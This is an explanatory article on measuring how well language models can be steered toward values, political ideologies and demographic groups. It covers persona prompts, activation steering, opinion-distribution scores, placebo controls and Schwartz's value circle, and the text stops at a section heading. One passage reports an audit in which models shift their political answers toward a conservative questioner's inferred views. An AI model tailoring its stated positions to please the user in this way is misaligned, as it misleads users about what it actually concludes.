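# Measuring how well language models can be steered toward specified values and perspectives

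## What does it mean to steer a language model toward a value or a perspective?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Chat assistants built on these models answer questions on almost any topic, including ones people disagree about. Steering a model toward a value or perspective means getting its answers to express it. *Steerability* is how far and how accurately a given method does this. Much of the research uses political and moral questions, partly because researchers can check the answers against opinion polls.

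Suppose a researcher asks a model whether gun laws in the United States should be stricter, should be less strict, or are about right, and adds nothing else. The reply is the model's *default*. The researcher then repeats the question twice, first telling the model to answer as a conservative from a rural part of the country, then as a person who prizes equality above all else. If the model is steerable on this question, the second and third answers fit their instructions.

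It is hard to define when an answer fits a perspective or a value. When the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked Americans this question about gun laws, 19 percent of conservative Republicans wanted stricter laws, 33 percent wanted less strict ones, and 48 percent called the current laws about right. A model that answers "less strict" every time it plays the rural conservative sounds plausible but misses the most common view among the people it is supposed to portray. There is no such poll for the egalitarian. Putting equality first narrows down the reasons a good answer could give but leaves the answer itself fairly open. An egalitarian might want stricter laws because shootings fall hardest on poor neighbourhoods, or might distrust laws that disarm the poor and leave the police armed.

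### Targets and means

The *target* is whatever the instruction names. It may be a single value, such as equality or loyalty. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests 32 values drawn from published inventories and asks for each at four strengths, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". The target may also be an ideology, which is a set of positions under one label. For example, *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) instructs a model to "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Another kind of target is a community, which shares a place, a culture or an institution. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) targets an organisation and requires the model to apply that organisation's own policy. Other studies target the demographic groups that pollsters tabulate. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 22 such groups, sorted by traits such as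 region, income, race, religion and party. The target can also be one person, whose views no poll reports.

The most common method is the *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person or group member. Santurkar and colleagues tried three forms. They told the model to pretend to be, say, a Democrat; gave it a short biographical answer in free text; or included an earlier survey question in the prompt with the party affiliation already filled in. For each question they kept whichever form brought the model closest to the group, so their score is a best case over three prompts.

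The prompt can state principles instead of describing a person. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) list statements in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) under the line "You abide by the following principles", and examine how the answers change as they add more statements. The prompt can also give example answers that the target person or group gave to other questions, and leave the model to extrapolate from them.

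The remaining two means reach inside the model. At each layer a model turns its input into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and a researcher with access to them can alter them directly. Kozlowski and colleagues find a direction for a contrast such as soft–hard by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposed words. At the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) they then change the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to

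$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} \pm \alpha \|\mathbf{x}\| \,\hat{\mathbf{a}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the direction scaled to length one and $\alpha = 0.33$, so the push is a third as long as the activation itself. Directions can stand for values too. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) extracts one for each of twelve Chinese social values, and on fresh examples these directions told choices that followed the value from choices that went against it with an average accuracy of 0.84.

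*Fine-tuning*, finally, continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour, so that the change persists without any instruction. It can also make the model harder to steer the other way with prompts. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained copies of three models toward one or the other pole of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Prompts asking for the opposite pole became less effective as training went on.

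Miehling and colleagues expect fine-tuning and changes to activations to be generally stronger than prompting, but both require access to the model's internals or a training budget, and most users can only write prompts. A steerability score therefore describes a model combined with a particular steering method, since a model that no persona prompt can steer may still change after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

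### Reading an answer

Comparing a model with a group requires describing both in the same form. For survey questions, that form is the *opinion distribution*, which is the share of a group, or of a model's probability, that falls on each answer. Pew Research Center (2017) asked Americans how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, and 30 percent answered "a great deal", 29 percent "a fair amount", 27 percent "not too much" and 13 percent "not at all". These percentages are the opinion distribution of US adults on that question. Each party also has its own distribution. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) reported that 43 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans in the same polling chose "a great deal".

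A model could put 97 percent of its probability on "a great deal" and 1 percent on each of the other three answers. Its top answer would match the public's, so by that test it would represent Americans perfectly, even though it would show almost none of their disagreement.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues put the survey question in multiple-choice form with lettered options and read off the probabilities of the letters. In an invented example, A to D get 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, E, the option to refuse, gets 0.05, and the rest goes to tokens that match none of the options. Dividing the first four by their sum, 0.80, gives a distribution of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent. The probability of refusal is calculated separately as E's share of the total for all five options, which is 0.05 out of 0.85, or about 6 percent. The method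 takes little compute and gives exact probabilities, but only for the first token after one particular layout of the question. Since the order of the options can affect the result, Dierking and colleagues present their two options in both orders and average the results.

When researchers can't access a model's next-token probabilities, they can ask the same question many times and count the replies. This *repeated sampling* has sampling error, as a poll does. If the true share of an answer is 30 percent, a count over 100 replies will typically be off by four or five percentage points. Researchers can also prompt the model to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer, but these estimates may differ from its next-token probabilities.

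People mostly meet a model's views in *free text*, which has no answer letters to count, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide what position the text takes. Dierking and colleagues removed the options from their questions and had a model rate the replies on a seven-point scale. Some versions of a model that no longer picked the requested option in multiple choice could still argue for it in their own words, so the two formats gave different results.

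Judges can also score the same answer differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had two judges place assistants' answers about gun control on a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction). Many of the answers were a single uninformative word, such as "yes", and the judges handled those differently, so their scores correlated at only 0.40.

### Three kinds of pluralism

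Steerability is one of several things people may want when they ask a model to fairly represent more than one point of view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three of these in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and later work has largely adopted their terms.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about gun laws, the model would present the cases for stricter laws, looser laws and no change. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window produces false balance.

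A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If matched to US adults, it would answer "a great deal" to Pew's question about legal access 30 percent of the time. It is hard to say which population a general-purpose assistant used across the world should match.

A *steerably pluralistic* model takes a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group, and gives a response that "is consistent with, or follows from" $a$. Steerability tests measure this property. A model asked to speak as a rural conservative fails the test if it gives an Overton-style answer that surveys all sides, because it has ignored the instruction, even if the survey is fair.

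The distinctions are less clear in practice. An ethical doctrine may allow only one faithful answer to a question, but members of a group disagree with one another, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that faithfulness to a group then needs a different measure. Santurkar and colleagues in effect use the distributional one. They steer the model toward a group and measure how closely its opinion distribution matches the group's, so what they call "steerability" is distributional pluralism applied to a chosen group. In the rural conservative example, a model that answered "less strict" every time might pass the looser test of consistency, but it would fail the distributional test badly. Sorensen and colleagues call this failure "flattening", in which a broad label stands in for the varied people it covers.

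Researchers also disagree about whether faithful responses are enough. The definition above concerns responses, but *Whose Alignment?* requires the model to apply the target policy, not just produce responses that fit it. In one of the domains it studied, models reached similar output accuracy even though their decision processes matched the policy to very different degrees. Most steerability scores measure only outputs, so they would rate such models about equally.

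### Who needs the measurement

Makers of personalised assistants need steerability so that an assistant can adapt to each user. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. A personalised assistant has to be accurate for one person without changing the rest of its behaviour, and does not need to reproduce the spread of opinion among vegans.

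People who simulate surveys need a model to reproduce the spread of answers within each group. They want to test a questionnaire on a model before paying for human respondents, or to fill a simulated society with plausible citizens. A model that always answers as a group's most typical member would is useless to them, even if each answer sounds right.

Auditors of political slant usually give a model a fixed questionnaire and place the result on a left–right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six models and found that on 500 strongly partisan survey items the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When they added one sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, even though nobody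 had told the models to adopt a persona. An audit that reports only the first figure therefore describes how a model answers one kind of questioner.

These users also disagree about whether a high score is good. The maker of an assistant wants one. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures steerability as the gap between a model's answers under a prompt that favours government power and its answers under one that favours individual rights, and treats a wide gap as a sign that the model is easy to manipulate. Santurkar and colleagues recognised that steering is useful for personalisation but worried that it could also reinforce polarisation and echo chambers, so they asked developers to treat their measure as a probe and not as a benchmark to maximise. A single number will not serve all three users, because one wants it to be high, another wants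 it to be low, and the third can use it only if it captures disagreement.

### Four things to find out

A more useful report keeps the parts separate. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, place the starting text, the user's goal and the model's output as three points in one space. Their task was rewriting, with dimensions such as formality and length, but the layout carries over to opinions. Let one axis run from free access to guns (0) to near-total restriction (1), and another do the same for abortion. A model starts at 0.8 on guns and 0.2 on abortion. The instruction asks for 0.3 on guns and does not mention abortion. The model lands at 0.4 and 0.5. It has covered four fifths of the distance requested, and it has also shifted by 0.3 on a subject that nobody raised. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

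So a measurement has to establish the model's default answers, the target the instruction sets, the answers after steering, and what else changes. Each is easy to get wrong. The default matters because a model that already favours stricter gun laws may answer the egalitarian prompt in the same words as before, matching the target perfectly without any change. The default also depends on the context the model infers, as Törnberg and Schimmel showed by adding one sentence. The target depends on the scale used. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sets "impose stricter gun control measures" against "protect broad Second Amendment rights", but many people would endorse both. After steering, a wide gap between the answers to two opposed prompts proves that the answers changed, but without a reference point for each target, nobody can tell whether either target was reached.

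A single-question test cannot detect whether steering a model on one issue also changes its answers on others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* put its question about free access to guns inside conversations about abortion, with users who differed only in their stated views on abortion. Grok, xAI's assistant, answered with just "Yes" in 35 percent of its replies to strongly pro-life users, 6 percent of those to undecided users, and none of those to pro-choice users.

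## How does steerability differ from a model's default opinions?

A language model that isn't told whom to portray gives one distribution of opinions for each survey question. On gun laws, that distribution may be close to the Democrats' or the Republicans', but not both, because the parties disagree. Steering produces a new distribution for each target, so a steerable model could match each party in turn. Santurkar and colleagues scored default opinions and steerability separately, and later studies have reused their formula.

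### How OpinionQA scores a model

The OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls conducted from 2017 to 2021, on topics such as guns, genetic engineering and whether people trust their spouse with money. Pew also recorded respondents' demographics, so the researchers could calculate an opinion distribution for the whole sample and for each of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were *base models*, trained only to continue internet text. The others were trained further on human feedback to make their answers more useful and acceptable to people.

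Comparing a model with a group requires a distance that accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a group says that easy legal access contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of it on "not at all". The first model is closer to the group's answer, but the total variation distance is the same for both because it ignores order. The Wasserstein distance (WD) measures how far the probability has to move, which is one step for the first model and three for the second.

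Santurkar and colleagues divide this distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one. For two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$, their *alignment* is

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of answers to the question, leaving out refusal. A perfect match scores 1, and two distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. The two models above would score 0.67 and 0.

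Most real scores fall in a much narrower band. In a made-up example, a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four answers, and a model splits 70, 20, 10 and 0. The first three running totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the group and 70, 90 and 100 for the model. They differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which adds up to a distance of 0.6 steps and gives an alignment of $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.80$. A model that gave every answer 25 percent, using no information about the group, would score 0.83, while one that gave 100 percent to the group's most common answer would score 0.67. So a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, and a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

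The first of the two scores is *representativeness*, the alignment between the model's default answers $D_m$ and those of a group $G$:

$$\mathcal{R}_m^G = \mathcal{A}(D_m, D_G; Q).$$

The second is steerability. The researchers add a context $c$ that identifies the group, in one of the three forms described earlier, and average the best score on each question:

$$\mathcal{S}_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\max_{c}\ \mathcal{A}(D_m(q; c), D_G(q)).$$

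### What the nine models did

By default, none of the models represented Americans' opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any model was. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback also shifted the OpenAI models from resembling moderate, lower-income people toward resembling liberal, educated, higher-income people.

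The model text-davinci-003, the most recent of OpenAI's models in the study, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues compared it with an artificially sharpened version of each group's opinions, in which nearly everyone gives the most common answer. It came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, and gave Joe Biden a 99 percent approval rating. Its alignment with the real distribution of liberal opinion was 0.721, although an audit that looked only at top answers would have judged it highly representative of Democrats. The smallest model, ada, scored 0.798 with liberals and had the highest default score of the nine models for every ideological group. This is probably not evidence that ada understands politics well, since a model can score fairly well on this measure just by spreading its probability over the answers.

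The steering test used 22 of the groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. Most models moved closer to the group they were asked to portray, but ada did not. The improvements were modest, and in most cases the scores for all groups rose by roughly the same factor, so a model that had portrayed some groups better than others continued to do so.

The gap between groups was smallest for text-davinci-002, whose steered scores ranged from 0.795 for Muslims to 0.828 for Asian Americans. AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta had a range more than twice as wide, from 0.809 for atheists to 0.882 for people who had not finished high school, but it scored higher than text-davinci-002 for 21 of the 22 groups. A model can therefore portray most groups more accurately than another model but do so less evenly, and an average over groups hides that unevenness.

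### Level, gain and share of the distance closed

Steerability as Santurkar and colleagues define it is a final level. It includes whatever match the model had before anyone steered it. Consider two invented models that both have to portray the same group:

| | Default | Steered | Gain | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |

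X ends up closer to the group, so it wins on *level*. Y wins on *gain*, which is the steered score minus the default score, $\mathcal{S} - \mathcal{R}$. Y also wins on the *share of the distance closed*,

$$\frac{\mathcal{S} - \mathcal{R}}{1 - \mathcal{R}},$$

which divides the gain by the most the model could have gained. X had only 0.15 left to gain and Y had 0.40.

A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs the level and would choose X, because it doesn't matter whether the accuracy came from the prompt or was already there. Someone testing whether a persona prompt works needs the gain, measured on the same model and questions before and after the prompt is added. The share of the distance closed is more useful for comparing models that start from different places. However, it becomes erratic near the top of the scale, where a model that goes from 0.98 to 0.99 has closed half the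 distance even though the change may be noise. X's gain may be small because its default already resembles this group, rather than because it is hard to steer. Asking it to portray the group's opponents would show whether its answers can move.

A model's default and steered scores can be compared directly only if they come from the same questions. In the OpinionQA tables, text-davinci-003 has a default score of 0.683 for conservatives and a steered score of 0.748. The difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because the default score covers all 1,498 questions and the steered score covers only the 500 contentious ones.

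Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the same alignment formula to newer models. They used 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and had each model write out the percentages it expected for each answer. They scored the models with no steering and again after telling them to pretend to be from a given country, which yields the gain and the share closed:

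| Target | Model | Default | Steered | Gain | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | GPT-5 | 0.8348 | 0.8953 | 0.0605 | 37% |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8174 | 0.8625 | 0.0451 | 25% |
| Germany | GPT-5 | 0.8826 | 0.9129 | 0.0303 | 26% |
| Germany | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8280 | 0.8731 | 0.0451 | 26% |
| Germany | Aya-23-35B | 0.8175 | 0.8081 | −0.0094 | −5% |

On Germany, DeepSeek-V3 gained one and a half times as much as GPT-5, but each closed about a quarter of its initial distance from German opinion, and GPT-5 ended up much closer. The older Aya model moved slightly away from German opinion when asked to be German. Averaged over all the models, the persona prompt closed about 12 percent of the distance for each country. The stronger models did better, but most of the distance remained. These results are only loosely comparable with OpinionQA's because the survey, the targets and the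 way of reading the answers all differ.

### Picking the best of three prompts

The maximum in the steerability formula overstates how steerable a model is. Suppose the three forms of prompt score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on one question, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on a second, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on a third. Each form averages 0.8, but taking the best form for each question gives 0.9 every time. If the default score was also 0.8, the model appears to gain 0.1 even though none of the prompts works better on average than no prompt.

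The researchers also needed the group's real responses to pick the best prompt for each question, and anyone who has those responses doesn't need to simulate them. A fairer test would choose one form of prompt using half of the questions and report its score on the other half. It would also try the default question in three wordings, so that both conditions get the same number of attempts.

This flaw strengthens the main finding of Santurkar and colleagues, since the gains were modest even with the best of three attempts. But it weakens any claim that one model gained more than another, because a model whose answers vary more between prompts benefits more from taking the best result.

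A low score for one persona prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested demographic prompts on seven datasets with seven models and found that the wording and the model family strongly influenced the results. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of assigning a persona across 15 demographic groups. Writing the prompt as an interview, or hinting at the group through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", could reduce stereotyping and improve the match with the group. Among the five open models tested, OLMo-2-7B did better than Llama-3.3-70B, which has about ten times as many parameters.

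### Placebo prompts

Even with a single fixed prompt, a gain over the default shows only that the added text helped, and text that names no group might have helped as well. Santurkar and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the prompt format by putting a neutral instruction before each question, telling the model to read it carefully and select one of the options. The match between the base model davinci and the US population was 0.844 with this instruction and 0.793 without it. The two figures may not cover the same questions, so the difference is only suggestive. But the similar gains across the 22 groups would also fit the idea that the added text merely helps the model handle survey questions, which should raise its score for every group.

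Drug trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to prompts that described an imagined person by one detail at a time. Four kinds of detail pointed to a culture: country, name, food and words for relatives. The other five were placebos with little or no link to one: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 variants, such as sushi or biryani for food, each worded five ways.

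Two of the four datasets covered etiquette and cultural inference, where a person's background should matter. The other two served as a control and covered school and college science and everyday moral judgements, where the researchers expected background to matter much less. With 50 questions from each dataset, each model received 270,000 queries. For every question, the researchers measured how much the answers varied from one detail to another.

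In three of the four models, Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the placebos caused about as much variation as the cultural details did. The cultural details also changed answers to the science questions. Llama 3 changed as many as 15 of its 50 answers when the prompt mentioned a country or a food. Mentioning India changed 7 answers, and mentioning biryani changed 14. When asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses, Llama 3 said no if the person was learning the programming language Java. If the programming language was Groovy instead, it treated the question as one about grammar and said yes. GPT-4's answers varied least overall, and mostly where expected.

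These results mean that a change in a model's answers after a persona prompt is not, on its own, evidence that the model has taken on the persona's perspective. The results don't show that persona prompts fail, because the experiment measured how much answers varied, not whether they moved toward what people in each culture think. In the published conference version, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubt about the method to models that are not stable enough when a prompt contains arbitrary details.

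*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found more support for demographic prompts when models rated texts. Demographic details had more systematic effects than placebo details, which produced no notable pattern tied to particular details. But some of the changes after placebos were larger than those after demographic prompts, so a single steered answer is hard to interpret. Averaging over many questions and placebos could still separate the two effects.

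Researchers can address this by reporting the gain over a placebo prompt, which adds only an irrelevant detail, alongside the gain over the default. Suppose a model scores 0.70 by default, 0.76 when the prompt gives a house number, and 0.78 when the prompt names the target group. Its gain over the default is 0.08, but only 0.02 of that depends on naming the group. Researchers can also score the steered answers against the wrong group. If a prompt to answer as a Republican improves the match with Democrats just as much, it has probably improved something other than the portrayal of Republicans.

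The choice of default also affects the result. Santurkar and colleagues asked the question with nothing added. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) instead tells the model to use its "default judgment without adopting a culture or persona". *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes a condition in which the model answers as a human respondent from no particular country, under the same prompt structure as its steered conditions. This last default is the closest to a placebo, because it already asks the model to play a person and leaves out only which person. Other settings also need to be held fixed. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, the default condition samples up to 20 answers per questionnaire item at a setting that allows much random variation, while the demographic condition takes one answer per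 profile at a setting that allows little. A difference between those two conditions therefore can't be attributed to the demographic profile alone.

### Gains without the group's perspective

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, applied the OpinionQA formula to 23 open models and kept the default level, steered level and gain separate. The models rated how polite work emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, rather than answering poll questions. The study compared each model's ratings with those of human raters from the same group as the persona. Each text had only about six human ratings across all groups, so no model could be expected to score 1.

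Among the models trained to follow instructions, larger ones matched the human raters better, with a correlation of 0.85 between size and agreement. Across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much steering improved that agreement. A ranking of these models by their steered scores would mostly reflect how well they rate texts in general.

The average gain was also close to zero for the instruction-trained models, but profiles had opposite effects for different groups. Profiles of White people and of men brought the ratings slightly closer to those groups, while a profile of a Black rater lowered the match with Black raters by 0.033, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Profiles brought the base models closer to every group on average, and 10 of the 11 base models improved overall. Because base models spread their probability widely, which can inflate this kind of score,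 Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison using only each model's most likely answer. The base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, so the spread did not explain the gain.

The researchers then compared how much each profile moved the models' ratings with how much that group's ratings differed from the average rater's. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters judged comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, and the corresponding profile moved the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but the profile of a woman raised the ratings by 0.039.

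When models rate the politeness of emails, a profile can bring their ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from other people. The models rated the emails far too low, at 0.38 on average against 0.58 for humans. Almost any profile raised the ratings, which tended to improve the match regardless of whom the profile described. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that distinguishes the group from other people. For example, Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but models told to answer as Asian raters rated them more polite.

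## On which scales can a target value be specified?

No poll covers "a person who prizes equality above all else", so judging how well a model portrays one requires a scale that assigns a number to how strongly someone values equality. Psychologists and political scientists built several such scales to compare people and countries. Language model researchers have borrowed them both to write targets and to score the results.

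### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that people carry from one situation to another. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists ten: universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), conformity, tradition, security, power (control over people and resources), achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. The values form a circle in this order, so self-direction sits next to universalism. Two values are neighbours if the same action can serve both, and opposites if pursuing one gets in the way of the other, as with universalism and power.

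The circle is a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they need. A later version has 19 values and splits universalism into tolerance, protection of nature, and a commitment to equality and justice. A prompt that puts equality first therefore targets only one of the three parts of universalism.

Schwartz measures values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people in short sentences such as "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents say how much each person resembles them. The revised version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and six possible answers, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Researchers average the three answers for a value, then subtract the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. Someone who answers 5, 6 and 5 to the equality portraits scores about +1.0 on equality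 if their overall average is 4.3, but about zero if it is 5.3, because they rated nearly every portrait as like them.

A score on this scale is therefore a priority relative to the person's other values, so nobody can score high on everything. The portraits leave out context on purpose, although Schwartz notes that people's priorities at work or at home may differ from their general ones. The score also leaves out factual beliefs. Two people with the same score on equality may disagree about gun laws because only one thinks stricter laws save lives.

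### Moral foundations, national maps and political axes

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, covers only moral concerns. Its original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions, and renamed sanctity "purity". Respondents rate moral statements, and their average rating for each foundation measures how much weight they give it. Splitting fairness helps in specifying targets, because a socialist and a libertarian may both ask for fairness when the first means equality and the second means proportionality.

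The theory leaves out goals that aren't moral, such as pleasure and success. It also doesn't arrange the foundations in a circle or in opposing pairs, so it gives little guidance on what else should change when one foundation gains weight. Many statements also involve more than one foundation. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) labels "Children should be taught to respect teachers and elders, but also to question injustice" with both authority and fairness, so we can't tell from agreement alone which of the two a person had in mind.

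Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions from the World Values Survey to map countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses answers about God, national pride, obedience, authority and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and uses answers about trust, happiness, petitions, homosexuality and the priority of economic security. They weighted the answers by *factor analysis*, a method that finds which answers tend to go together, and placed each country at the average of its respondents.

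A country's average doesn't show how its people vary. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) grouped the survey's respondents by their scores on Schwartz's ten values and found five recurring types, the mix of which differed between countries. A model steered to a country's point on the map could match the average but resemble few of the country's citizens.

Political scales are the most familiar. People place themselves on a line from 0 (left) to 10 (right), or researchers calculate a position from their answers about policy. A position only makes sense within a country's politics. Someone at 7 in the United States often opposes stricter gun laws, but in Britain strict gun laws have support across the parties. A single line also can't represent someone who wants both high taxes and low immigration well, which is why two-axis scales separate economic questions from questions of authority and personal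 freedom.

The Political Compass, a free online test, is the two-axis scale that studies of language models use most often. It has 62 propositions and four possible answers, with no neutral option, and gives a score from −10 to 10 on each axis. Its makers have not published the scoring weights, or a study showing that the economic questions form one dimension and the social questions another. There is also no representative sample of human scores to compare with. If a persona prompt moves a model by two points, nobody can tell whether that is a small difference by human standards or one as large as the difference between two parties.

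### What should move along with the target

Suppose a researcher asks a model to value universalism more, without mentioning power, and its score on power falls. People who care a lot about universalism tend to care less about power, so a faithful portrayal should include some of that fall.

The circle gives a rough prediction. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, spaced 20 values evenly and took the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected relationship. With ten values the steps are 36 degrees, so for values $a$ and $b$ that are $k_{ab}$ steps apart by the shorter route,

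$$T_{ab} = \cos(36^\circ \times k_{ab}).$$

Universalism's neighbours, benevolence and self-direction, get 0.81. Conformity, two steps away, gets 0.31, and power, at the far side, gets −1.

The cosine describes the pattern, but it badly overstates the size. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people displayed in their conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposites. In units of standard deviations, a conversation that scores 1 on universalism should then score about 0.26 on benevolence and −0.17 on power. Three invented models, each asked to raise universalism by 1, show why this matters for scoring:

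| | Universalism | Benevolence | Power | Total movement off the axis | Distance from the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern | +1 | +0.26 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Model A | +1 | +0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Model B | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Model C | +1 | −0.25 | +0.20 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

A score that penalises all movement on scales other than the requested one ranks B first and ties A with C, even though C's power score rose along with its universalism score. A score based on distance from the human pattern ranks A first and C last. When scales are correlated, the penalty should therefore apply to the difference between the actual movement and the movement expected from the human pattern.

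Part of the expected movement can be an artefact of the scoring. If a model raises its raw universalism score by 1 on a ten-value questionnaire and changes nothing else, its overall average rises by 0.1, and subtracting that average lowers its centred power score by 0.1. The human figures must therefore come from data centred in the same way. Correlations also describe only what is typical, so if the target is a particular person who cares about both equality and status, that person's own scores should replace the human average. The same applies to political axes, because the correlation between economic and social views varies by country.

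### Do models reproduce the human pattern?

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel et al., 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, on the 57-item PVQ under five kinds of prompt. One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Others added a name, demographic details or a persona that the model had written. The "value anchor" prompt instructed the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

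For each model and prompt, the researchers correlated the 19 value scores across runs and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They did the same with the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, rotated one map to fit the other, and added up the squared distances that remained. This misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors. Names and demographic details usually produced a larger misfit than anchors, but Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12 with names alone in one setting.

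The anchors worked because each one also changed the answers about the other values. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and scores fell toward the opposite side of the circle, roughly in the shape of a sine wave. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this pattern. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the rest of the pattern must have come from the models.

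Newer models show it as well. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted seven models with Schwartz's descriptions of his ten values and used the 40-item PVQ. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human map, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model and on how the researchers mixed the ten personas into a population. Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B tied for the best match, ahead of the larger and more recent Qwen3-235B. Models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values also agreed with conservative political statements more often than those prompted with the opposite values.

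The prompts and the questionnaire arguably express the same theory, since Schwartz's definition of power mentions control over people and resources, and so do the portraits that measure it. This overlap easily explains why the score for the requested value rises, but it explains why the score for the opposite value falls only if the models also learned the theory itself, which psychologists have written about for three decades.

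Steering a model by changing its activations instead of its prompt avoids giving it a description that it could match to psychology papers in its training data. Abootorabi and colleagues steered models toward each of 20 values and recorded how often they chose answers that favoured each of the other values. Some methods build a steering direction by averaging the difference between activations for answers that do and don't express a value. With these methods, steering toward one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. Other methods search for the direction that makes the wanted answers most likely. They changed the target value about as well, but their effects on other values were almost unrelated to the circle.

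Two steering methods can get the same score on the requested value yet portray quite different people. Even the best method matched the circle only loosely. The similarities between its directions had a rank correlation with the theory of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. Some of that agreement may come from texts that express several values at once. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured texts with a single value label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two families of methods remained.

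### What a questionnaire measures in a model

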